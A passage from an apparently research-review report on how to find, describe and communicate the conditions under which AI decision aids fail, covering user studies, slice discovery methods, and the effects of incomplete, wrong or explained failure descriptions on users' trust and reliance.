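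Anticipation accuracy rose for 18 of the 20 (p = 0.0009), and the effect was large by convention (Cohen's d = 0.88). People without graduate-level training in computer science gained more (0.20 against 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1), perhaps because they knew less about language models beforehand. Some participants' accuracy was still as low as 25% after the teaching.

The next table gives the results by subject. The last column is the aid's accuracy on that subject, where the card from the earlier experiment gave one. (The card combined psychology with sociology, and marketing with management.)

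| Question subject | Anticipation accuracy before teaching | After teaching | Aid's accuracy on the subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global facts | 0.13 | 0.87 | 42% |
| Questions that fit no description | 0.00 | 0.63 | |
| Sociology | 0.33 | 0.67 | 86% |
| Elementary mathematics | 0.60 | 0.92 | 60% |
| Logical fallacies | 0.36 | 0.64 | 78% |
| Psychology | 0.47 | 0.73 | 86% |
| Public relations | 0.24 | 0.47 | |
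| Marketing | 0.50 | 0.67 | 85% |
| Business ethics | 0.67 | 0.83 | |
| Government and politics | 0.50 | 0.63 | |
| Computer science | 0.33 | 0.33 | |
| Anatomy | 0.50 | 0.40 | |
| Statistics | 0.50 | 0.31 | 59% |
| Machine learning | 0.50 | 0.08 | 43% |
| Moral scenarios | 0.64 | 0.12 | 44% |

Business ethics was the only subject that improved without being mentioned in the descriptions. The four subjects that got worse were not mentioned either, and Stringham and colleagues think participants matched those questions to descriptions that did not fit. In the clearest example, moral scenarios, participants expected the aid to fail on 16 questions before the teaching and on 3 afterwards. They had learned that the aid does well on sociology, and may have counted questions about right and wrong as sociology. The description of sociology was correct, but it apparently led people to trust the aid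 on a subject where it is wrong more than half the time.

A similar calculation with the bird aid shows how much bad matching can reduce the benefit of a description. When the 60% user recognises a woodpecker and names it herself, she gains 0.4 right answers on average, because the aid is right about only 20% of woodpeckers. When she mistakes an ordinary picture for one the description covers and answers it herself, she loses 0.35 on average, because the aid is right about 95% of ordinary pictures. If she makes that mistake once for every woodpecker she recognises, she loses nearly all of the gain.

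The fall on machine learning is harder to interpret. Participants probably expected the aid to fail because they matched these questions to the description of quantitative questions, on which it tends to fail. Expecting failure was sensible, since the aid was right on only 43% of machine learning questions, yet the study scored almost all of these judgements as wrong. The opposite happened on elementary mathematics, where participants who had learned to expect failure scored 0.92 even though the aid was right on 60% of the questions.

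The few questions from each subject may have been unrepresentative. Or the researchers may have scored something slightly different from what they defined. Their main text defines the measure as predicting whether the model will succeed or fail on a question, but their appendix says the test evaluated participants on whether they chose the correct options "based on the onboarding", meaning the teaching. If so, the scores show how well people applied the taught rules, which may differ from how well they predicted the model's errors.

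The questions that fit no description matter even more to the overall result. The researchers added five of them to check whether people would apply the rules too widely. The right response was to recognise that no description applied, apparently by choosing "uncertain". Nobody did this before the teaching, when there were no descriptions to compare the questions with, but 63% of responses were right afterwards. These five questions out of twenty contribute 0.63 × 5/20, or about 0.16, to the average gain. The two groups of participants gained 0.11 and 0.20 over all twenty questions, so the overall average lies between those figures and the five questions account for at least three-quarters of it.

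Knowing when a rule doesn't apply is a useful skill, as the moral scenarios show. But without those five questions, there is little evidence that the teaching helped people predict where the aid would go wrong.

The design has other weaknesses. Participants judged the same questions twice, and no control group did so without the teaching, so some of the change could come from having a second look. The researchers recruited the participants, doctoral students in language technology and their friends, through their own network. They had first run a pilot with six crowdworkers, but even after rewriting the instructions they trusted only two of the six responses. This difficulty matters for deployment because ordinary users of a product will resemble the crowdworkers more than the doctoral students.

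### Knowing that the aid is wrong, and knowing better

Stringham and colleagues prefer anticipation accuracy because someone like the 20% user can learn where the aid fails without having a better answer, and team accuracy does not reflect that learning. The two measures also depend on different decisions. A user should predict that the aid will be right on a kind of case if a, its accuracy there, is above 50%. She should override it if a is below h, her own accuracy. The table gives some examples.

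| Aid's accuracy on this kind of case | User's accuracy | Better prediction about the aid | Better final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60% | It will be wrong | Her own |
| 40% | 30% | It will be wrong | The aid's |
| 60% | 80% | It will be right | Her own |
| 95% | 60% | It will be right | The aid's |

In the two middle rows, the best decision is the opposite of what the prediction suggests. A user with 30% accuracy who correctly expects the aid to be wrong on wrens should still accept its answer, because hers is even more likely to be wrong. A user with 80% accuracy should override an aid that she correctly expects to be right, because she is more likely to be right than it is. Training people to predict errors could therefore mislead them if they treat every expected error as a reason to override.

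Anticipation accuracy also starts high when the aid is good. A user who predicts "right" for all thirty bird pictures scores 73.3%. If she predicts "wrong" for the wrens and woodpeckers and "right" for the rest, she scores 86.7%, which is the best anyone can do from the description alone. With an aid that really was 90% accurate and had the same kinds of weakness, the same change would raise her score only from 90% to about 93%. Researchers would do better to report scores separately for the cases each description covers and for those it doesn't.

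Team accuracy is the right measure when users must answer immediately and have nobody to consult, such as a driver trying to see whether there is a traffic light ahead. Anticipation accuracy is more useful for deciding whether people have understood a description, or for judging a product whose users can get an answer elsewhere. Neither is enough alone, because a rise in anticipation accuracy shows only that a description could help if users had a good alternative, and a rise in team accuracy can come from lessons that taught people something other than the failure conditions, as the traffic-light lessons may have done.

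### Looking it up, asking or leaving it blank

In the experiments with birds and exam questions, participants could only accept the aid's answer or replace it with their own. Outside a laboratory, users often have other options. Stringham and colleagues call it an open challenge to guide people who recognise that they should not use a language model but cannot do the task themselves.

Suppose the birdwatcher can send pictures to an ornithologist who is right 97% of the time. If she sends the ten wrens and woodpeckers and accepts the aid's answers on the rest, she can expect to get 95.7% of the thirty right. Sending all thirty would raise that to 97%, but would take twenty more requests. If a general caveat led her to send ten pictures at random, she would get only 81.2% right. These figures don't depend on her own skill, so the 20% user, who gained nothing from the description when she could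 only override the aid, now gains 22 points from it.

The birdwatcher should ask an expert only if the help costs no more than the difference between the expert's accuracy and the aid's, multiplied by the value of a right answer. If a right answer is worth a dollar, she should pay up to 77 cents for help with a woodpecker, 57 cents for a wren and two cents for an ordinary picture. The same calculation applies to looking something up, except that she spends time instead of money.

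This helps explain the traffic flow result. Participants could always find a better route by selecting it and waiting three seconds, so they did not need expertise to improve on a poor recommendation. They knew from the briefing when it was worth waiting, which mattered only when time was short. The people monitoring automation in Bagheri and Jamieson's research apparently also gained by directing their attention better. People answering the exam questions, however, could rely only on their own knowledge.

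When users cannot reasonably get a better answer, it may be best to give none. In the assembly-line experiment by Bansal and colleagues, participants earned 4 cents for accepting a right answer and lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one. Under those payoffs, a user who accepted all thirty of the bird aid's answers would lose 40 cents. If she left the ten wrens and woodpeckers blank, she would earn 60 cents, even if she knew nothing about birds. A user who is right about those ten birds 60% of the time should also leave them blank, because answering them herself would lose her an average of 4 cents each.

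Team accuracy penalises this choice. If a blank counts as a wrong answer, the person who earned 60 cents scores 63.3%, ten percentage points below the person who lost 40 cents. Anticipation accuracy doesn't show whether users choose well either, because these payoffs make an answer worth accepting only if it is at least 80% likely to be right. On a kind of case where the aid is right 70% of the time, a user who predicts that it will be right is usually correct, but should still leave those cases blank. To test a description for such users, researchers would have to let them look things up, refer cases and abstain, and then measure what each choice cost as well as how many answers were right.

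A developer who wants a description to help all its readers can say in it what to use instead of the AI. "Often confuses these two woodpeckers" helps people who can tell the birds apart. Adding "so check a field guide" also helps people who can't, if they have one at hand and time to use it.

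## Finding failure conditions worth describing

In the bird experiment, the researchers knew where the aid failed because they had scripted its mistakes. A developer with a real model has to find the subgroups where it does badly, describe them, and check that the descriptions are accurate.

### Labels and complaints

The simplest way to start is to pick subgroups by hand. The developer sorts test cases with known answers by their existing labels and compares the model's accuracy on each subgroup with its overall accuracy. Mozannar and colleagues made the accuracy card for their traffic-light task this way. Their road photographs had labels for features such as the weather, and the card listed subgroups whose accuracy differed from the average at p ≤ 0.05. They did not correct for the number of subgroups they tried, and say many of the differences might not have survived a correction. A developer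 who tests forty labels at that threshold should expect about two to pass by chance. The differences can also be too small to matter. For example, the card gave the aid's accuracy as 76% on photographs with few pedestrians and 78% overall.

This method finds only failures that match a label. Stringham and colleagues point out that even if a model does well on every labelled subgroup, it may do badly on subgroups that nobody has labelled. Sometimes an outsider thinks of the right combination to test. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, give the example of Buolamwini and Gebru, who found in 2018 that leading companies' facial recognition was significantly less accurate on women with darker skin.

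User complaints can also point to subgroups that nobody thought to test. But people complain only about errors they notice, and the errors that most need describing are the plausible ones that people miss. Complaints also leave out successes, so fifty reports of misnamed woodpeckers don't show whether the aid gets 20% of woodpeckers right or 99%. The developer still has to collect woodpecker pictures and measure the aid's accuracy on them.

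A program can take over some of this sorting. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025), an algorithm proposes errors that probably belong together, and a person confirms whether they share a pattern. The task was to detect toxic comments, and a typical pattern was errors on comments about one demographic group. On several of these patterns, the best algorithms needed a person to check only 2–10% of the available examples. People had already defined these patterns, though, so the test doesn't show that the method would find a new one.

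### Grouping errors in an embedding space

An *embedding* is a list of numbers that a neural network computes for an image or a text, so that items with similar content get similar numbers. The numbers serve as coordinates that place each item at a point in an *embedding space*, where two pictures of woodpeckers should lie close together. CLIP, a widely used model, places images and phrases in the same space, so a program can also measure how well a phrase fits a picture.

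*Slice discovery* algorithms search an embedding space for clusters of cases that a model often gets wrong. A slice is a subgroup that may not have been described yet. *HiBug2* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of method. The first finds clusters and then describes them. The second has an AI model label every image with attributes, then looks for attributes associated with errors. The paper cites several studies in which the first kind often produced incoherent clusters. The second kind automates the hand-picked approach. It always yields a description, but it can find only subgroups that its labels can describe.

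The program that produced Mozannar and colleagues' lessons finds the clusters first. It looks for regions where people would do better if they changed how they use the aid, so it picks out a weakness in the aid only if people do not already allow for it.

1. *Record what people do.* Twenty-five people judged traffic-light photographs with and without the aid. This gave the researchers 400 examples that showed both the person's own answer and whether she had used the aid's. Statistical models trained on these examples then estimated the same two things for the rest of the photographs.

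2. *Score each photograph.* The program calculates how much people would gain on it by using the aid's answer, and how much by ignoring it, compared with what they already do.

3. *Search for a region.* A photograph with embedding e belongs to a region if ‖w ∘ (e − c)‖ < γ. Here c is the centre of the region, γ is its radius, and w is a list of weights that stretches the region in some directions and squeezes it in others. (The list e also includes the aid's answer.) The program adjusts c, γ and w to make the total gain as large as possible. Penalties discourage regions that are too small or too large, or that mix photographs where people should use the aid with ones where they should ignore it. In one test, a region had to hold between 1% and 20% of the data, and at least 80% of its cases had to call for the same decision.

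4. *Repeat.* The program searches for the next region and counts only the gain that earlier regions have not already provided. It discards regions that add too little.

5. *Describe the region.* A language model reads captions of 15 random photographs from inside the region and five from outside, and writes a short description that separates them. The program then finds the outside photograph that fits the description best and the inside photograph that fits it worst. It adds both to the examples and asks for a new description.

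The researchers illustrate the last step with a region of empty highways at night. The first description covered highways at night in various weather but did not mention traffic, because the captions mentioned cars only when there were some. The program then found a photograph of a crowded city street at night, which helped the language model identify the missing detail. Two rounds later, the description specified a "clear and uncongested highway during the night".

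Tests of the whole procedure were less encouraging. To check whether the search finds real regions, the researchers simulated an aid and a person with known strengths and weaknesses, such as an aid that was good in daylight and bad on highways. They then scored how closely the regions the program found matched the ones they had built in, where 1 is a perfect match and about 0 is chance. The program scored 0.02 on road photographs, 0.07 on photographs of everyday scenes and 0.17 on exam questions. It mostly did better than the rival methods, but those methods were also close to chance.

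The program also wrote the vague descriptions in the traffic-light lessons, all ten of which included the words "depict various". One likely reason is that the language model read captions instead of looking at the photographs, so it could not name a cause of failure that the captions left out. Another is that the program chooses a region before trying to describe it, so it may choose one that has no short description. The researchers say a better method would find and describe regions at the same time. The exam descriptions were clearer, probably because the program had each question's subject name as well as its text. But one read "Various questions on different topics such as algebra, biology, public relations, and statistics", which could describe the whole exam.

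Vague descriptions are a common problem. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (2025) found that Domino, a well-known slice discovery algorithm, can give descriptions too generic to show what sets a slice apart. Another algorithm, Spotlight, gives no descriptions.

### What people conclude from a group of errors

If the algorithm can't describe a slice, a person can look at the cases in it and say what they have in common. Johnson and colleagues tested how often people get this right. They trained a model to detect objects in photographs and ran two slice discovery algorithms, Domino and PlaneSpot, on five kinds of object: airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. Each algorithm produced 20 slices. For comparison, the researchers made 20 more groups from random photographs in which the model had missed the object.

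The participants were 15 computer science students with some training or experience in machine learning. Each saw 12 groups of 20 photographs, with the model's errors marked, and for each group wrote a description of where the model did badly. Three people described each group, which gave 180 descriptions.

To check each description, the researchers then used CLIP to find photographs that fitted it, confirmed up to 40 by hand, and compared the model's accuracy on them with its accuracy on 100 typical photographs of the same object. They counted a description as correct if accuracy was at least 20 percentage points lower on the photographs that fitted it. The table's first column excludes 44 descriptions for which they could not find 15 matching photographs.

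| How the group was chosen | Correct descriptions | Photographs that fitted the description, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |

Overall, 70 of the 136 descriptions (51%) were correct. Only Domino did significantly better than random errors. These percentages are approximate because an accuracy figure based on 15 photographs can have a standard error as high as 13 points, so some descriptions near the 20-point threshold must have been misclassified. The matching photographs also came from the collection that the algorithms had searched, so participants may have already seen some of them.

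People found the algorithms' slices easier to describe than random errors, and their descriptions fitted more of the photographs. But descriptions that fitted more photographs were no more likely to be correct. Those that fitted at least 15 of the 20 were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all descriptions of slices from the two algorithms. Johnson and colleagues think this happens because the algorithms look for groups with many errors, and so may pick an unrepresentative sample. For example, a slice might show 20 photographs of broccoli on pizza, most of them ones where the model missed the broccoli, even if the model found it on every pizza the algorithm left out.

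Participants also disagreed about how to describe the slices. All three gave equivalent descriptions for only a quarter of the algorithms' slices, and all three descriptions differed for 30%. A developer who asks one colleague to interpret a slice may therefore get a confident, plausible description that another colleague would not have written.

The remedy is to test each description on cases chosen without regard to whether the model got them right. *GH-ESD* (2025), a method for finding errors in object detection and image segmentation, does something similar. A language model helps to propose where the vision model might fail, and a statistical test checks each proposal against the vision model's errors. *CB-SLICE* (2026) instead ranks slices, because people rarely have time to analyse them all and some reflect only noise. It favours slices whose errors are consistent and whose members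 lie close together in the embedding space. Johnson and colleagues found that slices that looked coherent to people were no more likely to yield a correct description, which is a reason to doubt the second criterion.

### Recovering patterns that are known to exist

Stringham and colleagues tested whether four discovery methods would describe failure patterns the researchers already knew about. These were the school mathematics standards and exam subjects where a model's error ratio was at least 0.5. They gave the methods the models' errors without the labels.

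The simplest method, called Direct, gives a language model all the wrongly answered questions and prompts it to describe what they have in common. D5 gives the language model both right and wrong answers and prompts it to describe how they differ. The third method is Mozannar and colleagues' program. The fourth, Mapper graphs, divides the embedding space into overlapping clusters and merges neighbouring ones when this raises the product of coverage and error ratio.

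Another language model rated how well each method's best description matched each known pattern, on a scale from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect). Its ratings agreed closely with a human judge's. The researchers consider a description rated 4 detailed enough to teach from, whereas one rated 3 often leaves out something important and can mislead.

| Errors searched | Known patterns | Direct | D5 | Mozannar and colleagues' program | Mapper graphs |
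|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, school mathematics | 1 | 3.00 | 2.67 | 3.00 | n/a |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, school mathematics | 5 | 3.67 | 2.40 | 3.13 | 3.00 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, school mathematics | 7 | 2.86 | 3.29 | 3.00 | 3.62 |
| Claude 3 Opus, school mathematics | 4 | 3.92 | 3.33 | 3.00 | 3.67 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, school mathematics | 7 | 3.66 | 3.43 | 3.05 | 3.00 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, mathematics exams | 5 | 4.47 | 2.93 | 2.40 | 4.53 |
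| GPT-3.5-turbo, health exams | 2 | 3.50 | 2.83 | 2.67 | 1.67 |

Direct had the highest average score, about 3.6, and Mozannar and colleagues' program scored about 2.9. Only two of the 27 scores reach 4, both for the mathematics exams. Every subject in those exams met the threshold, so there was little to find beyond the subjects' names.

Stringham and colleagues don't know why asking a language model works better than clustering, and say finding out would be far from straightforward. Embeddings may group questions by the wrong feature. For example, a problem about two trains may lie closer to other problems about trains than to problems that need the same kind of equation. The scoring may also favor Direct. It counts only the best match to each known pattern, so adding false descriptions doesn't lower a method's score. Direct isn't given the questions that the model got right, so it can't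 check whether a pattern is just as common among them.

The researchers expected a single pattern to be easier to find than several, but the results did not support this. GPT-4o had only one pattern, and no method in the table scored above 3 on it. Giving the methods the models' written reasoning had mixed effects. Direct's score rose from 3.00 to 3.67 for GPT-4o and fell from 3.92 to 3.00 for Claude 3 Opus. Where scores fell, the descriptions tended to be about a problem's complexity or number of steps instead of the mathematics involved, and users could do little with a warning about "complex" problems.

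Stringham and colleagues conclude that finding failure conditions is the weakest step, and that this may explain why Mozannar and colleagues' lessons did not help people with the exam questions. It probably contributed, although that test left little room for improvement.

### What a stronger model leaves to describe

In school mathematics, GPT-4o was weak on only one standard, which contained a much smaller share of its errors than GPT-3.5-turbo's five weak standards did. This suggests that a stronger model makes fewer, more scattered errors, so there is less to describe.

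However, the threshold could produce this result by itself. Suppose an update halves the bird aid's errors on every kind of picture. The errors are as concentrated as before, with half of them still on woodpeckers. But the error ratio on wrens falls from 1.5 to 0.43, below the threshold of 0.5, so the share of errors in qualifying subgroups falls from 87.5% to 50%. The researchers also left out one mathematics standard on which accuracy was 0%, because it would have distorted the analysis. Unless the answer key was wrong, a kind of problem that a model always gets wrong would be the easiest failure to describe.

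Even if the errors stay concentrated, descriptions become less useful as the aid improves. After the update, the aid identifies 60% of woodpeckers correctly, so the user who is also right 60% of the time gains nothing by identifying them herself.

All five models in those tests are now old. Evidence on newer models is mixed, and those models have since been superseded too. *Toward Interactive Understanding of Code APIs* (2026) used another AI system to classify the failures of Claude 4 Sonnet, Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 3 Flash when they explored unfamiliar software functions. Small models often gave input in the wrong format, but none of these three models' failures were formatting errors, and only 0.7% were hallucinations. Over 90% were reasoning errors or cases in which the model stopped exploring too soon. Formatting errors are easy to describe and spot, but "makes reasoning errors" doesn't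 tell a user which answers to doubt.

Saban (2026), in *FailureScope*, gives clearer evidence that the wording of a task is a poor guide to failure. He tested 18 models on 2,664 tasks and kept the 1,253 that at least one of four leading models failed. When he grouped these by their text alone, 45.2% fitted no group. When he grouped them mainly by which models had failed them, only 3.0% fitted no group, and the groups often mixed very different tasks, such as knowledge questions and programming. These groups also helped predict the failures of a model left out of the analysis. Results from the model most similar to it ranked a group that the left-out model tended to fail above one that it tended to pass 88% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

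A developer could use such groups to choose tests, but a user who sees only the task might not recognise the groups, even though a language model labelled each one. More than half the results showing which model passed which task were also missing, so the findings rely partly on estimates. Saban filled each gap with that model's average, which may have made some tasks look more alike than they are.

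In other work, failures follow conditions that people can state. Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, altered 100 mathematics problems in seven ways, such as paraphrasing them or adding irrelevant text, to produce 4,473 tests. The four models broke down at different levels of difficulty for different alterations, but all were weak on conflicting instructions and on questions with an impossible premise. A short warning could describe either weakness. Users could probably act on the first by rereading their requests. The second is harder to act on, because people who ask such questions usually believe the premise.

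Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, also found patterns in models' errors. They rated more than 16,000 test questions on 18 scales, such as how much logical reasoning or specialist knowledge a question demands, and used the ratings to predict whether a particular model would answer a particular question correctly. Their predictions were better than those based on embeddings, especially on new kinds of task. This is strong evidence that language models don't fail at random. People can understand each scale, but users won't rate a question on 18 scales before deciding whether to trust the answer.

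Some errors do vary at random from one attempt to the next. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models the same questions at least 30 times and divided the total error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

On a multiple-choice question, bias is a tendency to pick the same wrong option, and variance is inconsistency between attempts. Variance accounted for a larger share of error the longer the models reasoned. Within one model family, larger models were more consistent on easy questions but tended to be less consistent on the hardest, although that trend was noisy.

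If an aid gets a random 40% of attempts at some kind of question wrong, a developer can still publish that rate. But a description that names a specific confusion, such as mixing up two woodpeckers, is only useful if the aid makes the same mistake each time. For inconsistent errors, a better remedy may be to ask several times and compare the answers, which users can do without knowing which questions are risky. Hägele and colleagues report that asking again often fixes such failures.

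When a standard test contains few errors, developers can search for more. *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision-Language Models using RL* (2026) trained one model to ask questions about images that another model would get wrong. It found 126 failures, compared with 109 for the best alternative method, and explored 11 skills that no other method had tested. *ProbeLLM* (2026) also searches for failures, in language models, and groups them into recurring types. It reports a much broader range of weaknesses than fixed tests reveal. These searches show that a weakness exists but not how often it affects ordinary users. A developer needs that frequency to know how much of the aid's total error a description covers.

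### How many descriptions to give

Each extra description covers more errors but gives the user more to remember and more chances to misapply one. The first few are usually the most valuable. For the 60% user of the original bird aid, the woodpecker description adds twice as much accuracy as the wren description. Telling her to doubt the ordinary pictures too would cover the last error, but she would lose 23 points if she named all those birds herself.

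A developer can sometimes merge descriptions to save space. "Often wrong on wrens and woodpeckers" is enough for the user who is right 60% of the time, but a user who is right 30% of the time and follows it loses as much on the wrens as she gains on the woodpeckers. Merging therefore suits users who are much better than the aid on everything described.

GPT-3.5-turbo's five patterns each cover 7.5% of its errors on average. The single pattern for GPT-4o, the stronger model, covers 11.2% of a smaller number of errors. Stringham and colleagues note that five patterns burden users more than one does, but they did not test how many patterns people can remember. Mozannar and colleagues found ten regions for the road photographs and taught seven for the exam questions, but they didn't vary the number either.

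Software can track far more conditions than a person can. A program could rate each question on Zhou and colleagues' 18 scales and show the user how likely the aid is to be right. But that score would apply only to the one question, and users would have to trust it without knowing the reason for it. A developer could use software for the complicated patterns and descriptions for the few conditions that users can recognise themselves, such as conflicting instructions.

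## Descriptions that are incomplete, wrong or out of date

Developers miss some of an aid's failure patterns and misunderstand others, so many real descriptions will leave out failures or predict ones that never happen. The clearest evidence on how people respond to such descriptions over several weeks comes from research on cars.

### Three accounts of one cruise control

Adaptive cruise control holds a car at a chosen speed and slows it to keep its distance from the vehicle ahead. Its sensors can't handle every situation, so the driver sometimes has to take over. Beggiato and Krems (2013), in *The evolution of mental model, trust and acceptance of adaptive cruise control*, gave three groups of 17 drivers different descriptions of the same system. One group read about all the problems they would meet, another read an idealised account that omitted them, and the third read about additional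 problems that never occurred. All 51 drivers then drove the same 56 km of simulated highway three times within six weeks.

Throughout each drive, the drivers also did a visual task that took their eyes off the road. A driver who expects a difficult situation should do less of this task, so her rate of work shows whether she expected one. Beggiato's dissertation, *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*, reports the results.

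| | Complete description | Problems left out | Extra problems listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust and acceptance | Rose steadily | Slightly higher at first, then fell without recovering | Lower at first, then rose steadily |
| Understanding of the system | Matched experience from the start | Moved towards that of the fully informed group | Moved the same way, as the extra problems faded |
| Attention in difficult situations | Did less of the side task when problems were likely | Did less of it only after meeting the problem once | Became less wary of the extra problems by the second drive |

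The fully informed drivers experienced the same failures as those who had read the idealised account, but their trust kept rising. Beggiato concludes that failures do not reduce trust if people know about them beforehand. He also concludes that too much warning lowers trust only at the start, so suppliers should give drivers as much information as possible.

These measurements do not show how often users override a decision aid. Trust and acceptance are ratings. The side task is closer to behaviour, but it shows how watchful drivers were, not whether they took over at the right moments. Ratings may be a poor substitute for behaviour. Bianchi Piccinini, Rodrigues and colleagues (2015), in *Reaction to a critical situation during driving with Adaptive Cruise Control*, tested 26 drivers and found that their mental models of the system influenced how they reacted when it failed, but their trust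 in it did not. The advice to give as much information as possible is therefore sound for keeping drivers' goodwill, but it may be poor advice for a decision aid, where a user who overrides right answers because of a needless warning makes extra mistakes straight away.

Beggiato, Pereira and colleagues studied the same question on real roads in *Learning and development of trust, acceptance and the mental model of ACC*. Fifteen drivers new to adaptive cruise control (ACC) read about its functions and limits in the owner's manual, then drove the same route ten times in two months. Their trust and acceptance followed the *power law of learning*, changing less with each drive, and levelled off after the fifth, or about three and a half hours. But limitations that the manual had correctly described tended to disappear from the drivers' mental models if they never encountered them, just as the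 invented problems had in the simulator.

### Reading silence as assurance

Readers can also draw conclusions from a list of faults about the cases it leaves out. Suppose a user knows that the bird aid gets 73.3% of the thirty pictures right and reads that it gets only 20% of woodpeckers right. She can work out that it gets 84% of the others right, so she should rely on it more for those. But the others include the wrens, of which it gets only 40% right, and she has no way of knowing this.

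Wrens may be missing from the list because the developer tested the aid on them and found no problem, or because the developer never tested it on them. The list looks the same in both cases, so she can't tell from it whether the omission should reassure her. Someone who has read only "may make mistakes" can't be wrongly reassured in this way, because that warning doesn't distinguish wrens from anything else.

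Aids that mark suspicious items cause a similar problem. Alberdi et al. (2009) describe a computer tool that highlights targets of interest on a radar screen. If it fails to highlight one, even an experienced operator may miss a target they would have spotted without the tool. Notes printed beside cases work in much the same way, because a picture without a note looks like one that somebody has cleared. Cabrera and colleagues suspected that their notes had made people rely more on the aid for pictures without notes, which was harmless there because the aid was nearly always right on those.

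When some false headlines carry a warning, readers find the false headlines without one more believable than they would if no headline carried a warning. Pennycook and colleagues (2020) call this the *implied truth effect*. The parallel with decision aids is imperfect, since a reader judging headlines has no aid proposing an answer, but like the user of an aid, she cannot tell whether anyone has checked the item in front of her.

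Users who meet a failure they thought was ruled out may then trust the aid too little. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, found that people lose confidence in an algorithm more quickly than in a human forecaster after seeing both make the same mistake, and often choose the human even after seeing the algorithm do better. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), 75 people did forty rounds of a memory task with an automated aid, and a failure changed their trust more than a success did. These results fit the steady loss of trust among the drivers who had read the idealised account. An omission can therefore lead users first to accept wrong answers and later to reject right ones.

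A general warning may soften that reaction. In a 2002 experiment by Wickens, Helleberg and Xu, pilots who had been told that an automated system was imperfect reduced their reliance on it less after an error than pilots who had not been told. In *Understanding Technology Acceptance*, Mayer, Rogers and Fisk (2009) cite this as indirect evidence that expectations matter.

### When a partial description helps and when it harms

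The effect of an incomplete description depends on how much more the user doubts the cases it names and how much less she doubts the rest. This report combines the two in one formula. As before, p is a subgroup's share of all cases, a the aid's accuracy on it and h the user's own. Let u be the rise in her override rate on a named subgroup and d the fall in her override rate on an unnamed one. Then the change in team accuracy is

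Σ(named) p·u·(h − a) − Σ(unnamed) p·d·(h − a).

The formula rests on four assumptions:

- The user recognises which cases belong to a named subgroup.
- She overrides by setting the aid's answer aside and giving her own, and a case counts as overridden even if the two answers turn out to agree.
- Within each subgroup, the cases on which she changes her behaviour are typical, so she is right on a share h of them and the aid on a share a.
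- She can't look anything up, and her own skill doesn't change.

Suppose the user who is right 60% of the time on every kind of picture has already learned from experience roughly where to distrust the aid. She accepts its answer on all twenty ordinary pictures and overrides it on half of the wrens and half of the woodpeckers. Suppose also that naming a kind of bird in a description raises her override rate on it from 50% to 80%, and that leaving it out lowers the rate to 20%. The table shows the average results over the thirty pictures.

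| What the description names | Wrens overridden | Woodpeckers overridden | Right answers | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No description | 50% | 50% | 23.5 | |
| Woodpeckers only | 20% | 80% | 23.8 | +1 |
| Wrens only | 80% | 20% | 23.2 | −1 |
| Both | 80% | 80% | 24.4 | +3 |

Both partial descriptions accurately report a weakness, but the woodpecker one helps users and the wren one does harm. Each makes users doubt the aid more on the bird it names and less on the other, and doubt is more useful on woodpeckers because the aid is worst there. A developer who can describe only some of an aid's faults should start with the ones that would help users most to know about, which may not be the easiest to find.

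Even the woodpecker description can do harm. If the user already overrode the aid on 75% of woodpeckers, naming them could raise that only to 80%, a gain of a third of a point. The same fall in her doubt about wrens would still lose her a full point. People who have learned some of an aid's faults for themselves gain little when a developer confirms them, and may come to doubt the aid less where it has other faults.

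A user who doubts the aid too much benefits if she trusts it more on cases the description doesn't mention. Suppose she also overrode the aid on 20% of the ordinary pictures, and the description halved that rate because those pictures were not on its list. She would gain another 2.3 points, since the aid is right on 95% of the ordinary pictures and she is right on only 60%. That would more than offset the harm done by the wren description. Experiments that measure only total accuracy can't separate this gain from the gain on the named cases.

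The third assumption is the weakest, because users do not doubt pictures at random. If a user doubted two ordinary pictures, and one was the only ordinary picture the aid got wrong, she would get 1.2 right on average by naming both birds herself and one by accepting the aid's answers. Reassurance would then lower her accuracy even on ordinary pictures, where the aid is nearly always right.

The 80% and 20% in the example are invented. None of the experiments in this report shows how much override rates rise for named subgroups and fall for unnamed ones, so nobody yet knows how often a typical partial description does harm.

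### A true reason that raises reliance too far

Explaining why an aid fails can also reassure users. In *The role of trust in automation reliance*, Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003) ran three studies in which Cameron University students decided, with help from an automated aid, whether slides of terrain showed a camouflaged soldier. The students at first assumed the aid was trustworthy. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless the researchers had explained why the aid might err. The explanation increased their trust and reliance, even when the trust was unwarranted.

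One plausible account is that users take an unexplained error as a sign that the aid could fail anywhere, but see an explained one as an exception. The explanation may have reduced the students' doubt about every slide without showing them which slides to doubt. In the formula, every subgroup then counts as unnamed, and the override rate falls in all of them. Fewer overrides help people who are less accurate than the aid and harm people who are more accurate.

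Users who are told why an aid makes errors may not work out which cases to doubt. The explanation may then reassure them about the aid in general without telling them when it is likely to fail. A developer can reduce this risk by stating the consequence along with the cause. For example, "confuses these two woodpeckers when the head is in shadow" could be more useful to a user than an explanation of how the aid compares colours.

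### Warnings of failures that do not occur

A description can also wrongly list cases on which the aid is reliable as weak spots. In the formula, h − a is then usually negative, so every extra override lowers accuracy. Suppose five of the twenty ordinary pictures show sparrows, and a developer wrongly lists sparrows as a weak spot. If the 60% user had accepted all the aid's sparrow answers and now names 80% of those birds herself, she loses 1.4 right answers, or 4.7 points. She gained less than that in the earlier example from a description of both real weaknesses.

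A developer who infers a pattern from errors alone is likely to raise false alarms. Johnson and colleagues found that about half of the descriptions they could check were wrong.

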